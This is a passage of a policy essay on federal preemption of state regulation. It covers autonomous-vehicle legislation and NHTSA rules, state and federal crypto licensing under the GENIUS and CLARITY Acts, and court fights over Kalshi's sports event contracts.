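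It is unclear whether California could still suspend a permit. The state would argue that its permits govern driving on its roads, which the bill leaves to traffic law and registration. A manufacturer would argue that the state partly prohibits a robotaxi when it stops the company from operating it. The manufacturer's argument has some force because robotaxi companies usually run their own cars and have no other way to bring them to market.

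The bill would also bar states from requiring reports of the crashes it covers. Companies would report to a new federal database, which would replace the Standing General Order for automated vehicles. State agencies could see the data, under confidentiality rules. Reports would be due within 30 days of a crash, or 10 days after the company learns about it if that is later. Under those deadlines, the first report on the Cruise crash could have arrived after California suspended the company's permits. But companies would also have to report their mileage for five years, which the Standing General Order has never required and which researchers need to calculate crash rates.

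The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) supports the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo, the robotaxi company, also supports the bill and that unions oppose it. Testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, Brooks (2026) objected to a "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority".

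A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, according to Bill Sponsor. Debbie Dingell, its leading Democratic supporter, had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted against it, though she was confident that a bipartisan law would eventually pass, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). The full committee had not approved it by 6 December.

### Trucks and the surface transportation bill

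Legislation on driverless trucks has advanced further in Congress. In May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion bill that mostly funds roads and transit. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard for automated trucks (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Manufacturers would have to show that a truck drives at least as safely as a human. Automated school buses and trucks carrying hazardous materials would need a human on board.

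The bill would extend the existing preemption rules for commercial vehicles to automated ones. Under those rules, the Department of Transportation reviews state safety laws one by one. It can block a stricter state law if the law has no safety benefit, is incompatible with federal rules or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. In 2018 it used this power to stop California from applying its meal and rest breaks to many truck drivers. Truckers would get uniform rules where the department decided uniformity mattered, and states could defend their own rules with evidence.

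States are meanwhile making their own rules for driverless trucks, some of which unions oppose. According to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026), Teamsters California sued the DMV in August over its new regulations.

The transportation bill was not yet law on 6 December. Congress had extended the existing law only until 11 December (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*). After Democrats won the House in November, some advocates urged them to abandon the bill. Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the committee, said he would not start from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). The truck provisions may therefore return in 2027 even if the current Congress does not pass this version.

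### Rewriting the savings clause

The Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act would preempt jury verdicts rather than state statutes. Its official purpose is to prohibit common-law liability for failing to exceed federal safety standards (U.S. Congress, *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026*, 2026). Senator Deb Fischer and Representative Mike Flood introduced it in August 2026, and it was still before committees in both chambers on 6 December.

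A draft amendment posted by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) in May would change "does not exempt" in the savings clause to "exempts" and add "for failure to exceed such standard". Under that wording, Mazda would have defeated the Williamsons' claim just by showing that the standard allowed lap belts. The American Trucking Associations say similar language went into the BUILD America 250 Act.

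Supporters want protection from verdicts that in effect impose a new equipment rule. In 2024 a St. Louis jury awarded $462 million against the trailer manufacturer Wabash over a rear guard that met the federal standard when the company built it, although the judge later cut the award. *Congressman Flood Leads Bicameral Bill Cracking Down on Excessive Trucking Lawsuits* (Office of Rep. Mike Flood, 2026) reports the truckers' association's argument that NHTSA's expert judgement should outweigh hindsight in a courtroom. That is reasonable when the agency has recently weighed the evidence, but much less so when the standard is decades old. The 1966 Act also defines these standards as minimums.

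For now the change would have little effect on driverless cars, because there is no federal driving standard for companies to comply with. It would matter more if NHTSA adopted one, because a company whose car met the standard could then argue that an injured pedestrian who sued was in effect demanding a better car than the standard required.

### Brake pedals and driving behaviour

NHTSA spent much of 2026 adapting its old standards to driverless cars. Covington lists proposals to exempt such cars from rules on windscreen wipers and gear displays. On 26 June the agency also proposed to drop the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive, which would help Tesla sell its Cybercab. The cars would still have to stop within the same distance. A further proposal in October covered other manual controls and special lights to identify driverless vehicles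 (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*).

The brake proposal does not cover whether a car brakes at the right moment, which NHTSA called "an independent question" about the driving system's performance. This helps the states, because a federal standard for stopping distance doesn't preempt a state rule on when a car must stop.

A federal standard for driving behaviour would preempt state rules on the same subject. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants tests of "behavioral competencies" in force before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such tests are difficult to write because the Act requires them to be objective. A stopping test is the same every time, but the construction zones and hand signals a car meets vary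 widely. The Office of Management and Budget's federal regulatory agenda lists the project as still seeking public comment on how to assess performance.

In July NHTSA also announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to develop performance standards. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026) notes that Congress would have to act before the standards could override state law.

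Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has asked Congress for a faster route, a voluntary federal programme that would preempt state laws, Holland & Knight reported in July. NHTSA had just withdrawn an earlier voluntary programme, proposed under President Biden, partly because companies showed little interest in joining. Preemption would give them a reason to join. The safety benefit to the public would depend on the conditions of entry. Duffy's letter called for mandatory safety management systems and data sharing.

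### Did the failed bills cost lives?

In the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that passing either 2017 bill would have saved many lives. They point out that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, though they don't blame all those deaths on the bills' opponents. They say Congress should now keep states from regulating AI development. In *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (2026), Carney similarly blames lawyers who profit from crashes.

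The premise that driverless cars are safer has good support, at least for Waymo. The company compared its crashes over 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. It found about 80% fewer crashes that caused any injury and 91% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Waymo chose the methods, but its crash reports are public. A study with the insurer Swiss Re also found a similar reduction in injury claims over 25 million miles.

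There is not yet enough data to show how much safer the cars are in the worst crashes. If deaths occur at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used this formula in 2016 to calculate that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was lower than that of human drivers. Waymo's cars had also driven mostly on city streets in mild climates. Its results are little evidence of how safe cars from Tesla or smaller companies are, and they leave out incidents in which a car blocks an ambulance without touching it.

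Even if Waymo's figures are right, the bills probably wouldn't have saved many lives by now. Suppose the bills had led to ten times as many driverless miles by September 2025, or 1.27 billion instead of 127 million. Human drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so they would have killed about 14 over the extra distance. If the cars had prevented 90% of those deaths, the bills would have saved about 12 people.

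Assuming ten times as many miles is also generous. Waymo didn't open a fully driverless service to the public until October 2020, in Arizona, where state law posed little obstacle. Its cars kept their steering wheels and needed no exemption, and its fleet had only about 2,500 cars in late 2025. Frazier and Thierer themselves say the bills left states plenty of room and did not address overly restrictive state and local rules, which makes it less likely that passing the bills would have transformed the market.

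Higher exemption limits might have helped companies that design cars without manual controls. But one of these, Amazon's Zoox, applied for an exemption in September 2025 and was still waiting for NHTSA, rather than a state, at the end of June 2026. The truck developer Aurora also had to sue a federal agency over warning-light rules before it got a waiver.

The argument is stronger over the long run. In another RAND study, published in 2017, Kalra and David Groves estimated that introducing cars slightly safer than human drivers, instead of waiting for nearly perfect ones, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades, because the early cars would save lives while the technology improved. A national law that brought widespread adoption forward by even a year could save thousands of lives. But a serious crash can delay adoption, as Cruise found, so a law that weakened oversight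 might not speed it up.

### What did state permits catch?

The Cruise case is the best evidence for state permits, but the California DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. The permit gave California power to act on that information and gave companies a reason to tell the state the truth. Federal tools worked in other cases. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, which operates in Texas, after reviewing crash videos and reports filed under the Standing General Order. Waymo recalled thousands of cars under federal law after some drove through construction zones at speed.

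Local officials often noticed problems first but had the least power to address them. In Austin, the school district documented Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded more than 50 cases of driverless cars interfering with its work. That month, California's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid services over the city's objections. State regulators did not catch the problem through permitting, or at least the commission did not think it serious enough to delay the expansion.

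The problem persisted three years later. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers that a vehicle that can't deal safely with emergency crews is "a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. San Francisco took its complaints to Washington that month, after traffic jams on 4 July and failures during a power cut, according to DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*. Kevin Mullin, who represents part of the area in Congress, introduced a bill to set national rules for how the cars behave around emergency crews, ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reported. San Francisco's leaders supported the bill. They have no power to regulate the cars, so a federal standard would give them protection that their state had not.

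## Federal licences beside state licences: cryptocurrency

In 2025, Congress created a federal licence for stablecoins that a company can hold instead of a state one, an approach it did not use for driverless cars. Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed price, usually one dollar. A second bill, covering most other crypto assets, stalled in the Senate in September 2026.

### A licence from every state

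A company that moves money for other people generally needs a money-transmitter licence from each state where it has customers, except Montana. It must typically have a minimum net worth, a bond, and safe investments equal to what it owes its customers. It must also register with the Treasury Department, and operating without a required state licence is a federal crime. A Bitcoin exchange with customers in 30 states could therefore need 30 licences, although some states decided that their laws did not cover crypto.

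New York wrote separate rules for cryptocurrency. The Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox collapsed in 2014 after losing hundreds of thousands of its customers' bitcoins, and in June 2015 New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) introduced the BitLicense. A licensed company must hold the same type and amount of crypto that it owes its customers, and may not lend or pledge it. The company needs DFS approval before introducing a materially new product, and DFS inspects it at least every two years.

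The federal government had no equivalent licence, so for many exchanges state licences were the only ones available. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treated many tokens as securities, which would put them under its disclosure rules. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) treated Bitcoin as a commodity, but in ordinary buying and selling it could pursue only fraud and manipulation. The boundary between the two agencies' roles also shifted with elections. The SEC was aggressive towards crypto under President Biden and changed course radically under President Trump, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026).

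### What the licences cost

In a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office, industry participants estimated that obtaining every state's money-transmitter licence cost between $1 million and $30 million, including legal fees and bonds. The range is too wide to give a useful average, but even the lower figure is a lot for a start-up with no revenue. The exchange Bitstamp put the cost of its BitLicense application at about $100,000.

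Kraken and several other exchanges left New York in August 2015 rather than apply for a BitLicense. By May 2022, almost seven years after the rules took effect, only 22 companies held one, according to Deloitte's *NYDFS releases guidance for U.S. dollar-backed stablecoins*. New Yorkers had fewer exchanges to choose from and probably paid more as a result. We can't tell from this number how many of the missing companies were safe but found the process too expensive, and how many could never have met the standard.

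### What the licences prevented

The crypto failures of 2022 are a partial test of New York's licensing regime. FTX went bankrupt in November, after moving billions of dollars of customers' money to a trading firm that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled. FTX never had a New York licence, so its American exchange, FTX US, did not serve New Yorkers. New York's BitLicense rules also forbid what FTX did with its customers' assets.

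That was a smaller success for New York than it sounds, because most of the missing money had been on FTX's offshore exchange, which officially excluded all Americans. FTX US held money-transmitter licences in many other states but still failed with its parent, though its shortfall was far smaller. Those licences were designed for companies that wire cash and were not a substitute for a BitLicense. Another FTX subsidiary, LedgerX, had a federal licence from the CFTC for trading derivatives. It kept customers' money separate and stayed solvent.

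The crypto lender Celsius froze withdrawals in June 2022 and went bankrupt a month later. It had no BitLicense either, but New York's attorney general counted more than 26,000 New Yorkers among its victims. A licence requirement protects people only if the state can keep unlicensed companies out, which is difficult when anyone can open an account online.

Licensed companies also exposed customers to losses. Gemini, a trust company supervised by DFS, ran a programme called Earn that let customers lend their crypto to an unlicensed affiliate of Genesis, which held a BitLicense. Withdrawals stopped in November 2022, trapping about $900 million. DFS later found that Gemini had not properly vetted the affiliate and fined Gemini $37 million. The customers recovered their crypto in full in 2024, after a long bankruptcy and an agreement between Gemini and DFS.

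In September 2021, nine months before the freeze, securities regulators in New Jersey, Texas, Alabama and Kentucky took action against Celsius because it had not registered its interest-bearing accounts as securities. They acted almost two years before the SEC, which sued in July 2023, but their actions did not stop Celsius from taking deposits elsewhere.

New York's rules probably kept some residents away from FTX US, and the ban on lending out customers' assets looks well chosen in hindsight. The evidence for the ordinary money-transmitter licence is much weaker, which matters for the argument about cost because ordinary licences account for most of the expense of 49 licences.

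### States try to agree among themselves

In 2018 the Treasury Department recommended that Congress step in if the states had not harmonised their licensing within three years. By then companies could already apply through a shared online system, and a group of states had agreed to accept one another's review of parts of an application. In 2020 state supervisors introduced a single joint examination for payment companies that operate in 40 or more states.

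The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state regulators, published a model money-transmission law in 2021. It standardises definitions, net-worth requirements, bonds and the investments that a company may hold against its debts to customers. By 2025 about 30 states had adopted at least part of it. A company still needs a licence from each state, but it can give most of them the same information.

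States were making it cheaper to comply with their old laws while adding new ones for crypto, and the crypto rules have converged less. The Uniform Law Commission finished a model crypto law in 2017, but hardly any states enacted it. California passed its own licensing law in 2023, with requirements due to start in July 2026, though it allowed conditional licences for companies that New York had licensed by the start of 2023. Illinois passed its own law in 2025.

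### One standard in two versions

New York approved its first stablecoins in 2018 and supervised them under informal policies. It published those policies in June 2022, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *NY Department of Financial Services Releases Guidance for US Dollar-Backed Stablecoins* (2022). A month earlier, the stablecoin TerraUSD, which had no dollar reserve and depended on people's willingness to exchange it for a companion token, Luna, had collapsed. The two tokens together lost about $40 billion in value.

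The guidance applied to BitLicense holders and to trust companies that DFS had chartered, according to Cooley's *NY Guidance on Stablecoins Establishes Requirements for Reserve Assets and Redeemability* (2022). Three years later, Congress set a national standard in the Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins (GENIUS) Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025. The national standard is close to New York's.

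| Subject | New York guidance, June 2022 | GENIUS Act, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of reserve | At least the face value of all coins at the end of each business day | At least one dollar for each dollar of coins |
| What the reserve may contain | Treasury bills within three months of maturity, overnight loans backed by Treasuries, bank deposits, and government money-market funds, within limits | Cash, bank deposits, Treasuries within 93 days of maturity, short-term loans backed by Treasuries, and government money-market funds |
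| Redemption | At face value for any lawful holder, normally within two business days | "Timely", under a published policy, with the deadline left to regulators |
| Outside checks | Monthly attestation by an independent accountant, plus an annual one on internal controls | Monthly examination by an accounting firm, with the chief executive and finance chief certifying the figures |
| Interest to holders | No rule | Issuer may not pay any |
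| Issuer's bankruptcy | Reserve kept separate for holders' benefit | Holders paid first from the reserve |

Orrick's *NYDFS releases stablecoin guidance* (2022) quotes New York's requirement that the market value of a stablecoin's reserve be "at least equal to the nominal value of all outstanding units". An issuer with 100 million one-dollar coins in circulation breaks this rule if its Treasury bills and deposits are worth $99.5 million at the close of business. DFS must also approve the redemption policy in writing beforehand. According to the guidance, the accountant's monthly report has to test the reserve on the last day of the month and on a randomly chosen day, so an issuer can't borrow money overnight to look solvent at the end of the month.

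The federal statute is vaguer than New York's rules about redemption. In February 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, proposed a redemption limit of two business days, the same as New York's. Federal law goes further than New York's on audits of very large issuers, requiring companies with more than $50 billion of coins outstanding to publish audited annual accounts, as the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans notes.

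The bankruptcy provision is the main improvement that only Congress could have made, because bankruptcy is federal law. New York could require an issuer to keep the reserve separate, but it could not guarantee how a bankruptcy court would rank the holders' claims. If the reserve is too small, the GENIUS Act also gives holders a claim on the issuer's other assets ahead of every other creditor, according to Greenberg Traurig's *GENIUS Act Enacted Establishing a Regulatory Framework for Payment Stablecoins*.

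Congress's rules resemble New York's, but Congress may not have copied them. Full reserves were an obvious response to TerraUSD's collapse, and Senators Cynthia Lummis and Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed them in a bill the day before New York published its guidance. New York's more distinctive contribution was its experience with real issuers. In February 2023 DFS ordered Paxos to stop issuing a dollar coin branded by the exchange Binance. About $16 billion of the coins were in circulation, and holders were able to redeem them for a dollar each as the coin wound down.

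New York and Congress both still allow stablecoin issuers to keep reserves in banks, within limits that regulators set, so a bank failure can put those reserves at risk. In March 2023 Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, disclosed that $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion reserve was in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. USDC fell below 90 cents and recovered only after the federal government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

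### The $10 billion line

Once the U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025) takes effect, only approved companies may issue payment stablecoins in the United States, and knowingly participating in unapproved issuance will be a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A bank can ask its federal regulator to approve a subsidiary as an issuer. A company that isn't a bank can apply to the OCC or, if it has no more than $10 billion of coins outstanding, to a state regulator instead.

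The state option depends on federal consent. Paul Hastings' *The GENIUS Act* explains that a state's rules must be "substantially similar" to the federal ones. A committee of the Treasury Secretary and the chairs of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) decides whether they are. The test is a minimum, so a certified state may impose stricter rules than Congress does on the issuers it licenses.

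Once a New York company has more than $10 billion of coins in circulation, it has 360 days to come under federal rules, which the OCC and New York would enforce together, unless the OCC grants it a waiver. It can instead stop issuing new coins until the total falls below $10 billion. Binance's dollar coin would have exceeded that threshold when DFS shut it down.

A stablecoin issuer licensed by the OCC needs no state licence. Paul Weiss' *GENIUS Act Ushers in Comprehensive Federal Regulation of Payment Stablecoins* says the OCC alone will license, regulate, examine and supervise such a company, regardless of state licensing law. The Act therefore sets a ceiling on state licensing and provides a federal replacement. For most Americans, that replacement is stronger than what their state had, because few states had rules specifically for stablecoins.

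Liskow's *The GENIUS Act Seeks to Provide a Framework for Stablecoin Regulation* summarises the Act as preempting conflicting state law except for certain consumer-protection laws. New York should still be able to sue a federally licensed issuer that lies about its reserve, but it could not make that issuer apply for a BitLicense. Cases between these two are harder, such as a state rule on how quickly an issuer must answer complaints. Under another clause, a state's laws apply to issuers licensed by other states only to the extent that they would apply to a federally licensed issuer.

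Because issuers can choose their regulator, strict states face pressure even where they keep their powers. If New York demands more than the OCC does, an issuer can switch to the OCC, and New York then loses its right to inspect the company. Paxos had already applied to turn its New York trust company into a national one, and the OCC gave conditional approval in December 2025. This is concerning given how the OCC treated state enforcers before 2008. But Congress has now written the main reserve and redemption duties into the statute, so the OCC cannot choose to have no rule.

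State bank supervisors objected most to a narrower provision. It lets some state-chartered banks without federal deposit insurance transmit money in other states through a stablecoin subsidiary, without licences from those states. A customer could then depend on a supervisor in another state that officials in the customer's own state had no part in choosing.

### The rules of 2026

The standard did not take effect when the statute passed. Gibson Dunn's *The GENIUS Act* explains that the statute directs the Treasury, the federal banking agencies and the state regulators to write the detailed rules. The OCC, the FDIC and other agencies missed the July 2026 deadline, according to The Block's *OCC races to finalize GENIUS Act stablecoin rules by November* (2026).

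The OCC announced its final rule on 21 October 2026. The rule covers reserves, redemption, risk management, audits, custody and capital, and explains how a state issuer moves to federal supervision, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). It leaves out anti-money-laundering and sanctions rules, which the agency is writing separately with the Treasury. The OCC had not yet announced when it would accept applications.

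The Act and the OCC rule both take effect on 18 January 2027. PYMNTS's *OCC Races the Clock to Finish GENIUS Act Stablecoin Rules* reports that the statute sets the date as 18 months after enactment or 120 days after the regulators finish their rules, whichever is earlier. The 18-month limit applies because 120 days from the OCC's announcement would be 18 February. A fixed limit stops a slow agency from postponing a law indefinitely, though companies may have to comply before they know all the details.

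Exchanges have longer, until 18 July 2028, to stop selling coins from unapproved issuers, with an exception for qualifying foreign issuers. In August, the Treasury was still working out who could sell which coins when it published a proposal, described in *Treasury proposes GENIUS Act rules on who can sell stablecoin* (Cohn, 2026).

On 6 December 2026 the federal regime was six weeks from starting. New York's published standard had been in use for four and a half years, and its informal predecessor for about four years before that. The federal delay did less harm than it might have because Congress left the state rules in force while the federal ones were being written.

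### Covered securities, the older model

The bill for other crypto assets borrows from the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 (NSMIA). States had regulated sales of securities since Kansas passed a law in 1911, before any federal securities regulator existed. Many states not only required disclosure but also reviewed whether an offering was fair, and could refuse to let residents buy it. In 1980 Massachusetts kept ordinary investors out of Apple's first share sale because it judged the price too high. Apple's later success doesn't show that these reviews did more harm than good, because nobody keeps a list of the bad investments that the same reviewers turned away.

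NSMIA created a category of "covered securities" that states may not register, review or block before sale. The category includes mutual funds and shares listed on the major national exchanges. States may still collect fees and notices, and may investigate and sue over fraud.

For listed shares, the exchange's listing standards and the SEC's disclosure rules replaced state review. NSMIA also covered private offerings under an SEC exemption called Rule 506, which now raise more than $1 trillion a year. The SEC doesn't review those offerings before the sale. Many states had denied their own exemptions to sellers with a record of securities fraud, and NSMIA displaced those disqualifications. The SEC did not adopt a federal disqualification rule until 2013, three years after Congress told it to and 17 years after NSMIA.

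Most buyers in these offerings are wealthy or professional investors, who may need less protection. Even so, the same statute removed duplication for listed shares but for Rule 506 offerings left a gap that lasted most of two decades.

NSMIA also lets the SEC extend the category. In 2015 the agency used that power to override state review of certain public offerings of up to $50 million. Massachusetts and Montana sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the SEC in *Lindeen v. SEC* (2016). The SEC succeeded where the FCC failed in *Mozilla* because Congress had given the SEC the power to decide which buyers and sales the override covers.

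### The CLARITY Act

The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, or CLARITY Act, passed the House of Representatives in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134. It would divide crypto regulation between the SEC and the CFTC, and give most of it to the CFTC, a much smaller agency. Exchanges would register with the CFTC and follow federal rules on custody and market manipulation.

The House bill would also treat qualifying "digital commodities" as covered securities under state law, even though its main purpose is to establish that such tokens are not securities. Without this label, a state could apply its own definition of a security and require registration of a token that federal law had placed under the CFTC's oversight.

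The North American Securities Administrators Association, which represents state securities regulators, objected that the bill would weaken the officials who deal most often with small investors. For example, states acted against Celsius in 2021 because it had not registered its interest-bearing accounts, and most of the proof of fraud came after the company failed. A state with only its fraud powers might have had to wait for that proof. But the bill might well have left states free to bring the Celsius case, because an interest-bearing account is a different product from the token deposited in it.

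Supporters reply that a token sold online has no natural home state, and that states would keep their fraud powers, as they do under NSMIA. They also say opponents are rejecting federal protections that don't yet exist. Lummis, who leads the Senate's digital-assets subcommittee, said the bill's opponents had rejected custody standards for customers' funds, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). In November she made a similar argument about market manipulation. Senators never voted separately on either set of rules, so her description overstates what the vote decided.

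Her underlying point is still fair. FTX US failed while holding state licences, and a federal duty to keep customers' assets separate would have covered every customer in every state. But Congress could impose that duty on exchanges without ending state review of new tokens. These are different parts of the bill, and a legislator could reasonably want one without the other.

The Senate voted on 15 September 2026. The motion to begin debate on the CLARITY Act needed 60 votes and failed by 49 to 50, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). Preemption was not the main obstacle. Many Democrats had made their support conditional on ethics rules covering President Trump's crypto businesses, Crypto in America's *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (2026) reports. A bipartisan proposal would have barred federal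 elected officials from issuing digital assets and required them to sell related interests or put those interests in a blind trust. Five days before the vote, the White House had not responded to the proposal. Other opponents thought the whole bill too lenient on the industry, NPR reported.

The bill was still pending on 6 December but, like the SAFE Bet Act, will lapse when the current Congress ends. Patrick Witt, who took part in the negotiations as a White House adviser, said in November that parts of it might return as separate bills. He put the chance of that succeeding at "under fifty percent, but it's not zero", according to Basis Desk's *Patrick Witt* (2026).

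Companies have turned to the federal agencies instead, as PYMNTS's *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026) describes. The SEC can say which tokens it regards as securities, and under *Lindeen* it has some room to override state review of those that are. The CFTC has no general power to license exchanges for ordinary crypto trading, so it can't offer them a substitute for state licences. Some crypto firms also sell sports contracts on exchanges that the CFTC regulates, and they argue that federal law already displaces state regulation of those contracts.

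## An old statute read to displace state law: event contracts

Congress has never passed a law specifically about prediction markets, the online exchanges where people trade contracts on elections, the weather or football. The companies that run them argue that the Commodity Exchange Act, a 1936 statute that grew out of the regulation of grain futures, already stops states from applying gambling laws to contracts on a federally supervised exchange. One federal appeals court accepted that argument in 2026, and two rejected it.

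### How an event contract works

An event contract usually pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose the event is that the Las Vegas Raiders win a game by more than 7.5 points. One trader pays 40 cents for the "yes" side and another pays 60 cents for the "no" side, so the exchange holds the full dollar before the game starts. If the Raiders win by ten, the first trader collects the dollar, for a profit of 60 cents minus the exchange's fee.

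The price works as a rough estimate of probability. A trader who puts the chance at *p* expects to make *p* − 0.40 dollars on each "yes" contract bought at 40 cents. Anyone who thinks the Raiders have a 45% chance should therefore buy, which pushes the price up. If "yes" is trading at 70 cents by half-time, a trader who bought at 40 cents can sell and keep a 30-cent profit whatever happens next.

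A sportsbook offers much the same gamble, but it sets the odds, takes the other side of every bet and profits when customers lose. An exchange matches traders with each other and earns fees whoever wins. At common sportsbook odds, a customer risks $110 to win $100 on either side of the line and has to be right 52.4% of the time to break even. The two sides' break-even rates add up to 104.8%, and the excess over 100% is the bookmaker's margin.

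Sports made up more than 90% of trades in 2025 on Kalshi, one of the largest of these exchanges, according to appeals judges Nelson and Lee in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026). LexBlog (2026) put trading on all prediction markets at more than $25 billion in March 2026. Legal sportsbooks took about $12 billion in bets in an average month of 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because trading volume includes contracts on subjects other than sports and counts a contract again each time someone resells it.

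### The route through the Commodity Exchange Act

Kalshi's argument begins with its licence. The CFTC approved it as an exchange, or "designated contract market", in 2020 after a nine-month review. A designated exchange can list a new contract without the CFTC's permission if it certifies in writing that the contract complies with the Act and the CFTC's rules. Trading can open on the next business day.

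The Act also gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over certain transactions on these exchanges. Congress granted this jurisdiction in 1974 and extended it to swaps in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A swap is usually an exchange of payments, as when a company trades variable interest payments for fixed ones. The statutory definition is much wider and includes a contract whose payout depends on whether, or to what extent, an "event or contingency" occurs, as long as the event is "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

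Two savings clauses follow the grant of exclusive jurisdiction. One preserves the powers of state regulators "except as hereinabove provided", and the other preserves the jurisdiction of state courts. Separate provisions keep state law in force for trades outside registered exchanges and expressly override state gaming laws for a list of transactions. That list doesn't include trades on a designated exchange.

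Dodd-Frank mentioned gambling in a provision that let the CFTC prohibit event contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity illegal under federal or state law, or something similar, if the agency found them contrary to the public interest. The agency went further in 2011 with Rule 40.11, under which an exchange "shall not list" contracts involving the five named activities. The law firm Cahill (2026) notes that the rule neither defined those activities nor specifically required a public interest finding, and that nearly every attempt to apply it led to a dispute.

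If Kalshi is right, an exchange can certify a football contract one day and sell it in all 50 states the next, and no state gambling regulator can stop it, even if the CFTC does nothing.

### From elections to football

Kalshi first fought the CFTC itself. In 2023 it certified contracts on which party would control each house of Congress, and the agency prohibited them, reasoning that they involved gaming and activity that many states outlaw. Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that elections are neither a game nor an illegal activity. An appeals court refused to keep the contracts off the market while the CFTC appealed, so Americans could trade them before that year's election. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025, under new leadership.

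Kalshi won that case partly by giving "gaming" a narrow meaning. It told the appeals court that a contract involves gaming if it depends on a game, such as the Super Bowl, and that Congress "did not want sports betting to be conducted on derivatives markets". In December 2024 a competitor, Crypto.com, began offering contracts on sports, and Kalshi followed a month later. It later advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states". In March 2025 Nevada and New Jersey ordered Kalshi to stop, and it sued both states.

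The advertisements and the earlier brief became some of the states' best evidence, although a company may change its legal position and courts decide what a statute means regardless of what either side said before.

### The Third Circuit sides with Kalshi

New Jersey licenses sports betting but prohibits bets on its own college teams, and a violation can bring a fine of up to $100,000. A trial judge barred the state from enforcing its law against Kalshi's sports contracts. The Third Circuit upheld that order two to one on 6 April 2026 in *KalshiEX LLC v. Flaherty*, with Judge David Porter writing for the majority. Kalshi had to show only a "reasonable chance" of eventually winning, which can be less than an even chance under the court's test.

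Porter read the definition of a swap literally, reasoning that the result of a game is associated with a potential economic consequence because it can affect sponsors, advertisers, television networks, teams and local communities. New Jersey warned that this reading would cover bingo. Porter answered that Kalshi made no such claim, and that Congress had authorised the CFTC and the SEC to "further define" swaps, which would let them exclude far-fetched cases.

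The opinion rests on implied preemption, though Porter remarked that field preemption sounds a lot like express preemption. Much depended on how he defined the field. He defined it as trading on designated exchanges, where the CFTC's jurisdiction is exclusive, rather than as gambling, which the states had regulated for more than a century. He also found conflict preemption, because New Jersey's ban would bring back the patchwork of state rules that Congress meant to end in 1974. In his view, the first savings clause yields by its own terms to the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction, and the second preserves only common-law suits, such as those for fraud.

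Judge Jane Roth dissented. She agreed that the contracts fit the words of the definition but doubted that Congress meant it to be so broad. A bet on a neighbourhood ping-pong match also has a financial consequence, at least for the bettors. The Act forbids ordinary people to enter into swaps outside a designated exchange, so the majority's reading, taken to its limit, would make that bet a federal crime.

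Roth did not decide whether the contracts were swaps, because she would have ruled for New Jersey on preemption anyway. She applied the presumption against preemption and considered exchange trading too small a part of futures trading to displace gambling law. She concluded from the savings clauses that Congress had left room for the states. She also saw no conflict between state and federal law, because Kalshi could run a separate market for New Jersey residents and Rule 40.11 already prohibited Kalshi's sports contracts. The CFTC had not enforced that rule, but she wrote that an agency's inaction cannot preempt state law.

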